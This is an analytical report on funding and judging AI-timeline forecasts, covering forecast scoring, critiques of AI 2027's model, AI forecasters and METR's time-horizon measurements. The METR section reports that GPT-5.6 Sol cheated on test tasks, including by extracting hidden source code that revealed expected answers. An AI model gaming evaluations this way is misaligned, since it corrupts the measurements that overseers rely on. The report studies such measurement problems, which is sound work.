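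The superforecasters also disagreed with a group of 11 experts who were more worried about AI. The question the experts found most informative was whether the world in 2070 will still lack an AGI with good evidence of alignment (that it reliably does what people intend). It scored 14.71% with the experts and 0.37% with the superforecasters. A funder who commissions forecasts on the questions that experts find most informative may therefore get forecasts that don't change a sceptical reader's mind.

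### The case for ignoring timelines

Some people who work on AI risk think forecasts of when AGI will arrive get far too much attention. They argue that a good plan should work under many timelines, and that a strategy that changes with every new model is a bad one. For example, a campaigner who wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems has the same job whether AGI is two years away or ten.

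Some plans are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives several examples for governments, including building up technical expertise, learning to evaluate AI systems and setting up forums for international coordination. Other policies in the review do depend on timing. Strict near-term safety requirements assume short timelines, and a wait-and-see approach to retraining workers assumes long ones. But robustness to timing is a matter of degree. Even a campaigner has to choose between lobbying today's politicians and spending years building public support, which would be of little use if AGI is two years away.

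Another objection is that forecasting takes skilled people away from solving the problem. Even a perfect forecast of a disaster does not prevent it, and the choice between two safety techniques depends more on whether they work than on when AGI arrives. Some critics cite Amdahl's law from computer science, by which the gain from improving one part of a process is limited by how much of the process uses that part. If only a tenth of a funder's spending depended on timelines, and a better forecast made that tenth 40% more effective, the whole budget would be only 4% more effective. This is a strong reason for most safety researchers not to become forecasters, but a weaker reason for a large funder not to fund forecasting, since 4% of $100 million a year is $4 million, enough to pay for several studies. Some good forecasters would also not be good at technical safety work.

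Critics also say that people in the field already know enough to act, because the risk is high and may be close. But many of the people with the power to act have not reached that conclusion, and defenders of timeline research say it has helped persuade some of them, including some in governments. If persuasion is its main use, a funder should judge a forecast by whether it would convince an official who doubts that powerful AI is coming soon. Another update for people who read forecasts every week would be worth much less. The critics reply that dates frighten newcomers and can lead officials to quibble about the year. Funders could test these claims by asking officials what they did differently after reading a forecast.

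The critics' strongest argument is that people misuse forecasts. Someone who treats the median forecast for AGI as a deadline may abandon a project that would do the most good in 2029 and spend months looking for a faster one that turns out to be worse. A more accurate median would not correct this mistake, because the project could still be useful if AGI arrives later than the median.

### Planning for a range of dates

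The philosopher Toby Ord draws a different lesson from the same mistake. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), he argues that people should plan for a wide range of dates instead of siding with short or long timelines. His median for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from three to 100 years away. By transformative AI he means, roughly, AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

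Part of his argument is that informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range. He also points out that individual forecasters are less certain than their reputations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, is known for short timelines. Yet he gives AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. By this forecast, a planner who prepared only for the next term, the most likely one, would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

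Long projects can still be worthwhile under this much uncertainty. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. The book's expected value is therefore about 80% of what it would be worth if it came out in time. If a new forecast raised the chance to 30%, that would fall to 70%. The forecast would change the author's choice only if the value of her best faster project lay between those two amounts.

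More generally, suppose a slow project is worth V if it finishes in time and nothing otherwise, and a fast one is worth W either way. The fast project is better once the chance of running out of time exceeds 1 − W/V. If V is twice W, that threshold is 50%, and many fairly large changes in a forecast would not change which project is better. Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

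Ord thinks that governments and academics should do more to prepare for AI arriving early, but worries that specialists in AI risk may be betting on it too heavily. If so, they are misallocating money and people, and a funder could correct this without a more accurate forecast by planning for the whole distribution of arrival dates it already has. Ord's position is compatible with paying for forecasts, but he considers the uncertainty very unlikely to go away until the events are under way, so a funder should not expect any one study to narrow it much.

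### Which decisions turn on timing

Decisions that depend on timing usually involve a choice between acting now and building up something that brings benefits later. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, explains that this choice is difficult because work on growing a field is more valuable if it starts early, while other work is more valuable if it starts late, when the danger is close and people can see more clearly what will help.

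A better forecast often changes a career decision only if it moves an estimate past some cutoff. *Timelines to what?* gives the example of someone considering a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028, which would make her 40% more effective in each later year until the end of 2036. Assuming she achieves nothing while studying, she should enrol if less than two sevenths (about 29%) of what she could influence between 2027 and 2036 will be decided in the first two years. A forecast that raised her estimate of that share from 10% to 20% would not affect her decision, but one that raised it from 25% to 35% would. The post recommends weighting each year by the importance of the decisions made in it and by how much influence the person would have over them. The year in which AI crosses some technical threshold may be a poor guide to either.

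Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* compares scenarios in which AI companies fully automate their R&D by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques are most valuable in the earliest scenario, while outreach to students, support for junior politicians and the development of AI safety research in China are more valuable in the later ones. A forecast would therefore help a funder choose between projects from these two groups.

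That choice depends on leverage as well as probability. Leverage is how much good the funder could do in each scenario. For work to prevent an AI takeover, Forethought calculates it by multiplying the reduction in the risk of takeover by the value of the future if no takeover happens. Two of its researchers separately estimated that this future would be worth 1.29 and 1.54 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one, mainly because they thought faster progress made an extreme concentration of power more likely. If the two scenarios are equally likely, a person who could reduce the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do more good by focusing on 2027 only if she could reduce it by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points there.

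Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start at once may well meet that condition. It doubts that funders do, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a short time, and suggests that they focus on scenarios closer to 2035. If only the 2027 and 2035 scenarios were possible, and a funder could do 1.5 times as much good in the 2035 one, it should prioritize 2027 only if it thought that scenario more than 60% likely. A forecast that raised the probability of the 2027 scenario from 40% to 55% would not change the funder's priority, even though it would make that scenario the more likely one.

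Those estimates are weak evidence. Forethought calls them rough and says that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have favoured short timelines. For some funders, research on what their money could achieve in each scenario may be more useful than another forecast of which scenario will happen.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes using forecasts more modestly, to reduce the risk of surprise and show policymakers when to revisit plans that depend on timing. This may not require a precise date. A funder that has worked out in advance what forecast would change its decision can pay for regular, fairly cheap updates, and save the expensive study for when the updates come close to that point.

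## How to judge forecasts before they come due

Regular updates help a funder only if the people making them forecast well, and a funder usually has to decide whether to renew their grant long before it can tell whether they do. Open Philanthropy's grant for an AI expert panel at the Forecasting Research Institute covers two years. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that its LEAP panel has forecast AI's impact on society by 2040. With two-year grants, a funder would face about seven renewal decisions before it could score those forecasts.

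Even then, a single outcome would be weak evidence about which forecaster is better. Suppose one forecaster gives fast progress by the end of 2028 a 30% chance and another gives it 39%. If progress is fast, the likelihood ratio favouring the second forecaster is only 39/30, or 1.3. The foundation would have waited two years for weaker evidence than the 60% study would provide. It needs either many scored forecasts or some substitute for a score.

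### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which she gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she uses. Someone who knows that 30% of the questions on a platform usually resolve "yes" can be well calibrated by answering 30% every time, without knowing anything else about the questions.

The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

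- Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, so they have no reason to report a different one.

Suppose three forecasters answer the same 20 questions, and six of the events happen:

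| Forecaster | Ten questions on which five events happened | Ten questions on which one event happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30% | 30% | 0.21 |
| Ben | 50% | 10% | 0.17 |
| Cleo | 90% | 10% | 0.25 |

Ann and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but Ben's forecasts are more useful because he could tell the two sets of questions apart. Cleo could too, but she was so overconfident about the first ten that she scored no better than someone who answers 50% to everything. A standard formula separates the two qualities:

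- Brier score = b(1 − b) + calibration error − refinement

where b is the share of all the events that happened. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies. Refinement is the average squared gap between the frequency in each group of questions and b. Cleo's score is 0.21 + 0.08 − 0.04 = 0.25.

AI systems differ in the same ways. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI agents on at least 1,300 questions each. The agent built on xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest calibration error (0.003) but the worst Brier score (0.165), because its refinement was only 0.039. The most accurate agent, which used Anthropic's Opus 4.6, had a Brier score of 0.131 and a refinement of 0.073.

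A funder needs many questions to tell which of two forecasters is better. Ben scores 0.04 better than Ann on average, but luck affects each score so much that the funder would need about 70 unrelated questions before the expected gap was twice its standard error. But questions about AI progress are often related, because one strong new model can settle several at once.

### Accuracy on short-range questions

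The obvious way to judge distant forecasts early is to score forecasters on questions that resolve soon and trust the most accurate ones. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested this idea. It ran from June to October 2022 and brought together superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Of its 172 questions, 38 have now resolved.

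*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not clearly beat the trend line. Many of the questions suited the simple rules because they concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Still, a funder should ask what a panel of forecasters adds to a trend line, which costs almost nothing.

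Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with how worried they were about risks by 2100, so a funder cannot use the scores to decide which side to believe. Short-range skill may still help with long-range questions, but nobody can score those yet.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey in which 421 people, most of whom said they had some experience in AI, predicted AI progress in 2025. Those who expected machines to outperform humans at every task before 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. People with short timelines did tend to predict higher benchmark scores. But someone who has long timelines because she thinks benchmark scores are a poor measure of real usefulness might predict the same scores as someone with short timelines.

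A near-term question separates two views only if they lead to different answers. The Forecasting Research Institute worked with 22 people who disagreed about AI to look for questions resolving by 2030 that would most change their minds. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. A funder could similarly require grantees to accompany every long-range forecast with a few near-term questions on which they expect to beat people who disagree with them.

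Forecasters have made errors in both directions on the questions that reality has already settled:

| Question | Who forecast it | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on Cybench (hacking tasks), end of 2025 | 2025 survey | 62% | 82% |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (coding), end of 2025 | 2025 survey | 88% | 81% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | 2025 survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
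| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 2025 survey | 2% | about 0.6% |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (coding), end of 2030 | LEAP experts | 33% | at least 33%, years early |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power, 2024 | Tournament superforecasters | $4.50/kg | $7.50/kg |
| CO₂ captured directly from air, 2024 | Tournament superforecasters | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

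The tournament's largest error on AI was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about hydrogen and carbon capture, but on those questions their optimism made them less accurate.

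LEAP's experts expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Later sets of problems may be harder, but the question can no longer resolve below 33%.

Other people predicted far too much progress. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year, and someone else's 60% forecast that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize math problems during 2025. A failed 60% forecast is weak evidence against a forecaster, since four in ten such forecasts should fail. A funder who assumed that AI always moves faster than forecasters expect would have improved the table's forecasts for Cybench and revenue but worsened those for SWE-bench Verified and public concern.

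### Coherence and agreement

A funder can check immediately whether a forecaster's numbers are consistent. Suppose the forecaster gives fast progress a 30% chance. When asked separately, she gives a 50% chance that next year's models will complete month-long projects, and says fast progress has a 60% chance if they do and a 20% chance if they don't. Those answers imply a 40% chance of fast progress (0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20%), so at least one of her numbers must be wrong. The difference matters to the foundation in the earlier example, which would switch plans at 40%.

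Passing a coherence check is weak evidence that a forecast is accurate, because someone who is certain that progress will be slow can give perfectly coherent answers that are all wrong. Coherence checks are useful for finding careless work and for making forecasters reconsider their answers, as the superforecasters in the conditional-trees study had to do.

Another quick method is to score a forecast by how close it comes to other people's forecasts. Some researchers ask participants to predict what a panel will say later, which is how LEAP worded its question about three scenarios for 2030. This works if the panel is more accurate than the person being judged, but it gives low scores to people who are right when the panel is wrong. Before July 2025, for example, anyone who gave AI a good chance of a gold medal would have scored badly against the tournament's superforecasters.

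Judging AI forecasts by how close they are to a community's forecasts can favor the worse forecaster. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus's review of 11 of its own analyses, describes an attempt to improve the instructions given to an AI model by rewarding forecasts close to those of the Metaculus community. The new instructions did better than the old ones by that measure but worse on about 350 live questions, where they earned an average of 2.76 points per question and the old ones earned 4.71. Metaculus suggests several explanations, including out-of-date community forecasts, but has not tested them.

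### Back-tests on past questions

In a back-test, a forecaster answers questions whose outcomes the tester already knows. This doesn't work with people, because they remember what happened, but it can work with an AI model whose training data ends before the events. Liptay and colleagues used 1,417 questions written in October 2025 that resolved by December, saved about 10,000 web pages for each, and let the AI agents search only those pages. With so many questions, the test can detect a difference of 0.004 in Brier score, a tenth of the gap between Ann and Ben.

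The danger in a back-test is leakage, where information from after the question date reaches the forecaster. Anthropic's Opus 4.7, whose training data runs to January 2026, appeared to use later knowledge in this test. Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier score between models pretending not to know and models that did not know. Metaculus distrusts several claims that AI matches superforecasters, because they rest on back-tests in which the models may have seen the outcomes.

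Any fixed set of past questions also becomes outdated as new models are trained on later data. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) gives the example of a set that ended in January 2024, before the training cutoffs of newer models. Even a back-test without this problem covers only a few months, so it shows little about forecasts for 2030 or 2040.

Researchers can back-test statistical models over longer periods by fitting a curve to the data up to an earlier date and checking whether it predicts the rest. But they already know how the trend continued, which may have influenced their choice of curve.

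### Grading AI 2027

A detailed scenario makes near-term claims that people can check before its main prediction comes due. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over coding and then becoming superintelligent during 2027. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, graded the early part in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each quantity, the group compared the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace. Averaged across categories, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, though the group later put the figure at about 75%.

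Individual results varied widely around the average. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, a gain about a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The coding time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run, among those that fit the scenario, of the group's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in a published graph that turned out to contain an error.

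Several of these grades depend on the graders' choices. Using the 15 individual predictions instead of the categories gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 concern computing power. Uplift received only 17%. One of the graders explained in a comment on the site Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so a correction to the starting point looks like slow progress. AI Futures Project noted that METR's experiment showing a slowdown had not yet come out when the group wrote the scenario.

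At 65% of the pace, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of filling 2027. At 75%, it would run from roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project moved the 65% estimate to a period from mid-2028 to mid-2030 because it expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

This arithmetic assumes that the scenario is right about everything except its speed, and the grades for 2025 can hardly test that assumption. Someone who expected progress to stall in 2028 could have predicted the same revenue and benchmark scores for 2025, so the likelihood ratio between that view and *AI 2027* is close to 1 however many of the early claims come true. The group doubted that anyone could be highly confident by the end of 2026 about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027. It also graded its own work and acknowledged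 that at least one successful prediction was easy because it described what companies were already doing.

### The model behind the scenario

The scenario came with a statistical model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's coding far faster and more cheaply than a person. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, examined its equations and code. The blogger, a computational physicist, objected most to a curve that received about 40% of the weight in the simpler version. On this curve the time horizon first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

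- 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The curve reaches an infinite time horizon before the end of 2029, whatever its starting point. One reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date for superhuman coders, with a median of 2035. The date barely depended on the current ability of AI, which METR had worked hard to measure.

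titotal then ran the model backwards as a back-test. It implied that AI research was moving about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had himself guessed that AI tools had added only 3% to 30%. The critique also fitted two different curves to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

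Eli Lifland, one of the model's main builders, accepted several corrections and paid titotal a $500 bounty, but he disagreed that the builders should have left out influences they had no data on. He argued that a forecaster who expects progress to speed up should include her best guess of that effect, because leaving it out amounts to guessing zero. He called the model the "least bad" one available and said that publishing it let other people inspect the reasoning and improve on it. He first thought the critique would hardly change his median date, but later said the resulting changes might move it significantly. An updated version of the model had medians of 2029 and 2030 and still gave superhuman coders a 25% to 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

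Other readers took positions in between. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the critique but found its demand for a close match with past data too strict in places. *The practical value of flawed models* accepted many of the faults but still defended using imperfect models. Some commenters concluded that the forecast was mainly evidence of what its well-informed authors believed and that the equations added little.

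Ajeya Cotra's older model of AI timelines shows how much can depend on one guess. It assumed that better algorithms would add 30% a year to what a given amount of computing power could achieve. According to a retrospective quoted under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, growth of 30% a year compounds to a factor of about 4, and growth of 200% a year to a factor of about 240. Cotra had taken her figure mainly from one paper about an easy task, and had said she was least certain about this part of the model. A reviewer could have found the weak point in advance by changing one input at a time and seeing how much the forecast moved.

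Lifland's defence is a good reason to publish a model but not to rely on it, since the best available model can still have a likelihood ratio near 1. The defence is relevant, though, to whether a funder should renew a grant. titotal could find these faults within about two months because the code was public, and nobody can examine an expert's intuition in the same way. A funder may reasonably prefer a flawed model with open code to a panel that gives only numbers.

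### AI forecasters and the price of a forecast

AI could make forecasts far cheaper. The Forecasting Research Institute tests the accuracy of AI forecasts with ForecastBench, which avoids leakage by asking about events that have not happened yet. Each round has 500 questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and a computer generates the rest from data series such as share prices.

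In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on market questions. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), LEAP's superforecasters had expected AI to beat this benchmark by 2028, its experts by 2030 and the public by 2033. Parity in 2026 would put AI ahead of all three forecasts, though it has not yet beaten the superforecasters overall.

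In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, disputed the claim. The human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although discussion and updating normally improve their accuracy. The AI systems have answered different questions since then, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that the institute agrees is becoming less reliable. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. A reader of the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complained that the benchmark is instead biased against AI, because it compares one AI system with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than its individual members.

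Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. ForecastBench shows participants the price for each market question, and forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what a forecaster would score by copying the price. ForecastBench reports a Brier Index, equal to 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which constant guesses of 50% score 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* explains. The scores on market questions in August 2026, after an adjustment for difficulty, were:

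| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| The institute's baseline AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they had seen. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest, and both would count as significantly better if tested alone. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, so humans and machines did not differ in this respect. Dominus also points out that a forecast close to the market price does not prove copying.

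The lowest row of scores is the worrying one for a funder, because questions about automation inside AI companies rarely have a well-informed market price, and without prices the baseline models did little better than a coin toss. But those models could not look up the news, which the best systems can. In the study by Liptay and colleagues, human experts examined the Opus 4.6 agent's worst forecasts and found that it often misjudged whether political and business leaders would do what they had announced. This weakness may matter more, because forecasts of AI progress have to allow for many such announcements.

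Metaculus has compared its best human forecasters with AI systems on live questions. The humans won all four quarterly contests between mid-2024 and mid-2025, three of them by a statistically significant margin, and still led individual AI systems in May 2026. Metaculus projected that simple AI systems would catch up around June 2027. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026) predicted that the best AI systems would catch up in about six months.

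Forecasts have already become much cheaper. The agents that Liptay and colleagues tested cost between $0.14 and $0.55 per question, and a more elaborate system with a better Brier score (0.119) cost $1.68. At that price, $300,000 would buy almost 180,000 forecasts, not counting the work of writing the questions. A funder could request thousands of conditional forecasts, too many for any human panel, and check them for coherence, but it still couldn't score the answers about 2030 until those questions resolve.

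Cheap forecasts also change what is worth buying. In the earlier example, if the first study's result were "fast", the foundation could replace the second 60% study with an AI forecast that was right 60% of the time, and get it that afternoon for a few dollars. But an AI system that searches the web may well have read the first study, in which case its forecast would not be independent.

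## What measurements of automation can show

Human and AI forecasters of R&D automation both start from measurements of what AI does now. Even an accurate measurement can be a poor guide to the speed of AI research. For AI to speed up that research, a model has to be capable of a task, researchers have to use it for that task, using it has to save them time, and they have to turn the saved time into better AI. Much of a gain at one step can be lost at the next.

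Most published data concern the first step. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmark scores have risen fast, but that it is unclear how directly they translate into productivity at work. A funder therefore needs to know which step a proposed study would measure and how much of any gain there could be lost in later steps.

### What a model can do in a test

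METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation measures a model's time horizon:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a computer can grade, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
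3. It runs the AI model six times on each task, or roughly 1,000 runs in all.
4. Software and staff look for runs in which the model cheated, and human reviewers decide how to score them.
5. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks per model. The curve can be written as

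- P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a human needs, h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and k is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

The name "time horizon" misleads many readers. A model with a four-hour horizon usually finishes its work in much less than four hours, and it cannot do everything a person can do in that time. METR's human testers had little context, like new employees, so someone who knew the project well would probably have been faster.

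The estimates are imprecise too. METR's (2026) note on the method's limitations gives the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The researcher reporting this estimate had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The long-run trend is more reliable. Task lengths vary by a factor of about 10,000, so moderate errors in the human times hardly change the slope. But a systematic error in the times for long tasks could still make recent progress look faster or slower than it was.

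Measurements are weakest on long tasks. METR expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January 2026. Of the 31 that took eight hours or more, it had measured human times for only five (METR, 2026). The Decoder reported that only five tasks in the collection took 16 hours or more, and METR considered measurements above that length unreliable. Timing people on long tasks is expensive. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, one attempt at a 40-hour task costs $4,000, so the foundation's $300,000 would pay for 75 attempts, or three attempts at each of 25 tasks.

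METR ran into these limits when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
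| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR did not call any of these a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, which equals about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and hardly at all on the test itself.

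METR has since added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

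The models did worse on the tasks in the update that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are directly relevant to R&D automation because researchers have to decide which experiments are worth running.

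Horizons also vary between kinds of work. When METR applied its method beyond software, it found similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that even software benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in a real company. He cites OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, where the horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. These data measure real work more directly than a benchmark does, but they cover only four months, and Anthropic has not released comparable detail.

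### How much people use it

AI companies can measure use cheaply from their own logs. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that 77% of business uses of Claude through its programming interface were automation, meaning the user largely handed over the task, compared with about half of uses on its chat site. In January 2026 Anthropic found that Claude succeeded less often in real use as tasks got longer, much as in METR's tests. These reports cover customers' use, so they don't measure R&D automation inside the companies.

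Outsiders can count the code that AI tools label as theirs, but the totals are hard to interpret. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic's coding tool produces 2.6 million commits (saved changes to code) a week on GitHub. That is 4.5% of public commits, but less than 1% of all 275 million commits GitHub handles each week. Labelling practices also change. Amplifying (2026), which tracks coding tools, found that Cursor labelled almost none of its commits before February 2026 and then around a million a month that spring. Most of the apparent growth in Cursor's use therefore came from the change in labelling.

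A change in a company's use of computing power can be just as ambiguous. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent running AI models to write code internally had grown 100-fold in six months (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). Since a share cannot exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, but without the exact starting figure, readers can't tell whether it is now 5% or 50%.

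Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for AI companies and outsiders to track. Ten relate to the extent of automation and four to human oversight of it.

| Metric | Feasibility, in their view | Who should work on it | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests of AI R&D tasks | High | Companies | Tests are tidier than real research |
| Experiments comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Moderate | Companies | Results depend on the tasks and the people's skill |
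| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | Moderate to high | No recommendation | Gains may not be due to AI |
| Staff surveys on use and productivity | High | Companies; outsiders can design them | Answers are subjective |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | Companies, with confidential reports to governments | Staff may understate it |
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Companies; outsiders can build the software | Time spent is a poor guide to output |
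| Number of researchers and their performance | Moderate to high | Companies; outsiders can estimate numbers | Hiring also depends on funding |
| Computing power by activity | Moderate to high | Companies and governments; outsiders can estimate it | Customer demand also changes it |
| Computing's share of R&D spending | High | Companies, with confidential reports to governments | Larger training runs also raise it |
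| What AI may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Companies | Practice may differ from the rules |

Several of the metrics that cost the least to collect are the hardest to interpret. An accountant could calculate computing's share of R&D spending in an afternoon, but higher chip prices would raise that share even if AI did no more research than before. Headcount may even rise at first as AI automates research, because people become more valuable while the remaining work still depends on them. Tracking researchers' time is more direct, since a shift from writing code to checking AI's code would be strong evidence of automation, but it requires new software and staff who are willing to let a program monitor their screens.

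Most of these metrics also lag behind events. Chan and colleagues describe a case in which AI does almost all of the work, but a person still has to set the research direction. The metrics would then show high automation and little acceleration. If AI took over that last task, progress could speed up dramatically while the metrics barely changed.

Outsiders also cannot easily check the numbers. Chan and colleagues worry that companies will understate automation to avoid regulation. A company selling shares has an incentive to overstate it, and Infobae notes that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing for its stock market debut. A reader who does not know which motive is stronger cannot correct for the bias. Independent checks would help, and so would collecting several metrics with different faults.

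### From saved hours to finished work

Estimating a speedup from a time horizon requires detailed records of how people work. METR's note says researchers would have to measure how long someone spends writing instructions for the AI, waiting, checking its output and coding by hand. They could get this data from screen recordings or coding-tool logs. Randomised experiments measure the speedup more directly, but they cost more, and METR's own developer experiments show how hard they are to run.

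According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, studies have found that AI raises output by 50% in marketing, and productivity by 26% in software development and 14% to 15% in customer support. The gains are largest in structured work where output is easy to monitor. This work is also the easiest to measure, so the average published gain may be higher than the average across all work.

A large speedup on some tasks can produce only a small speedup in research as a whole. Suppose AI halves the time coding takes, including all the time spent checking. A researcher who spends half her time coding then does her whole job 1 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 1.33 times as fast. Research also needs computing power, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training models. If 1% more labour therefore adds a third of 1% to research effort, doubling the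 speed of coding multiplies research effort by 1.33^(1/3) = 1.10, a 10% increase.

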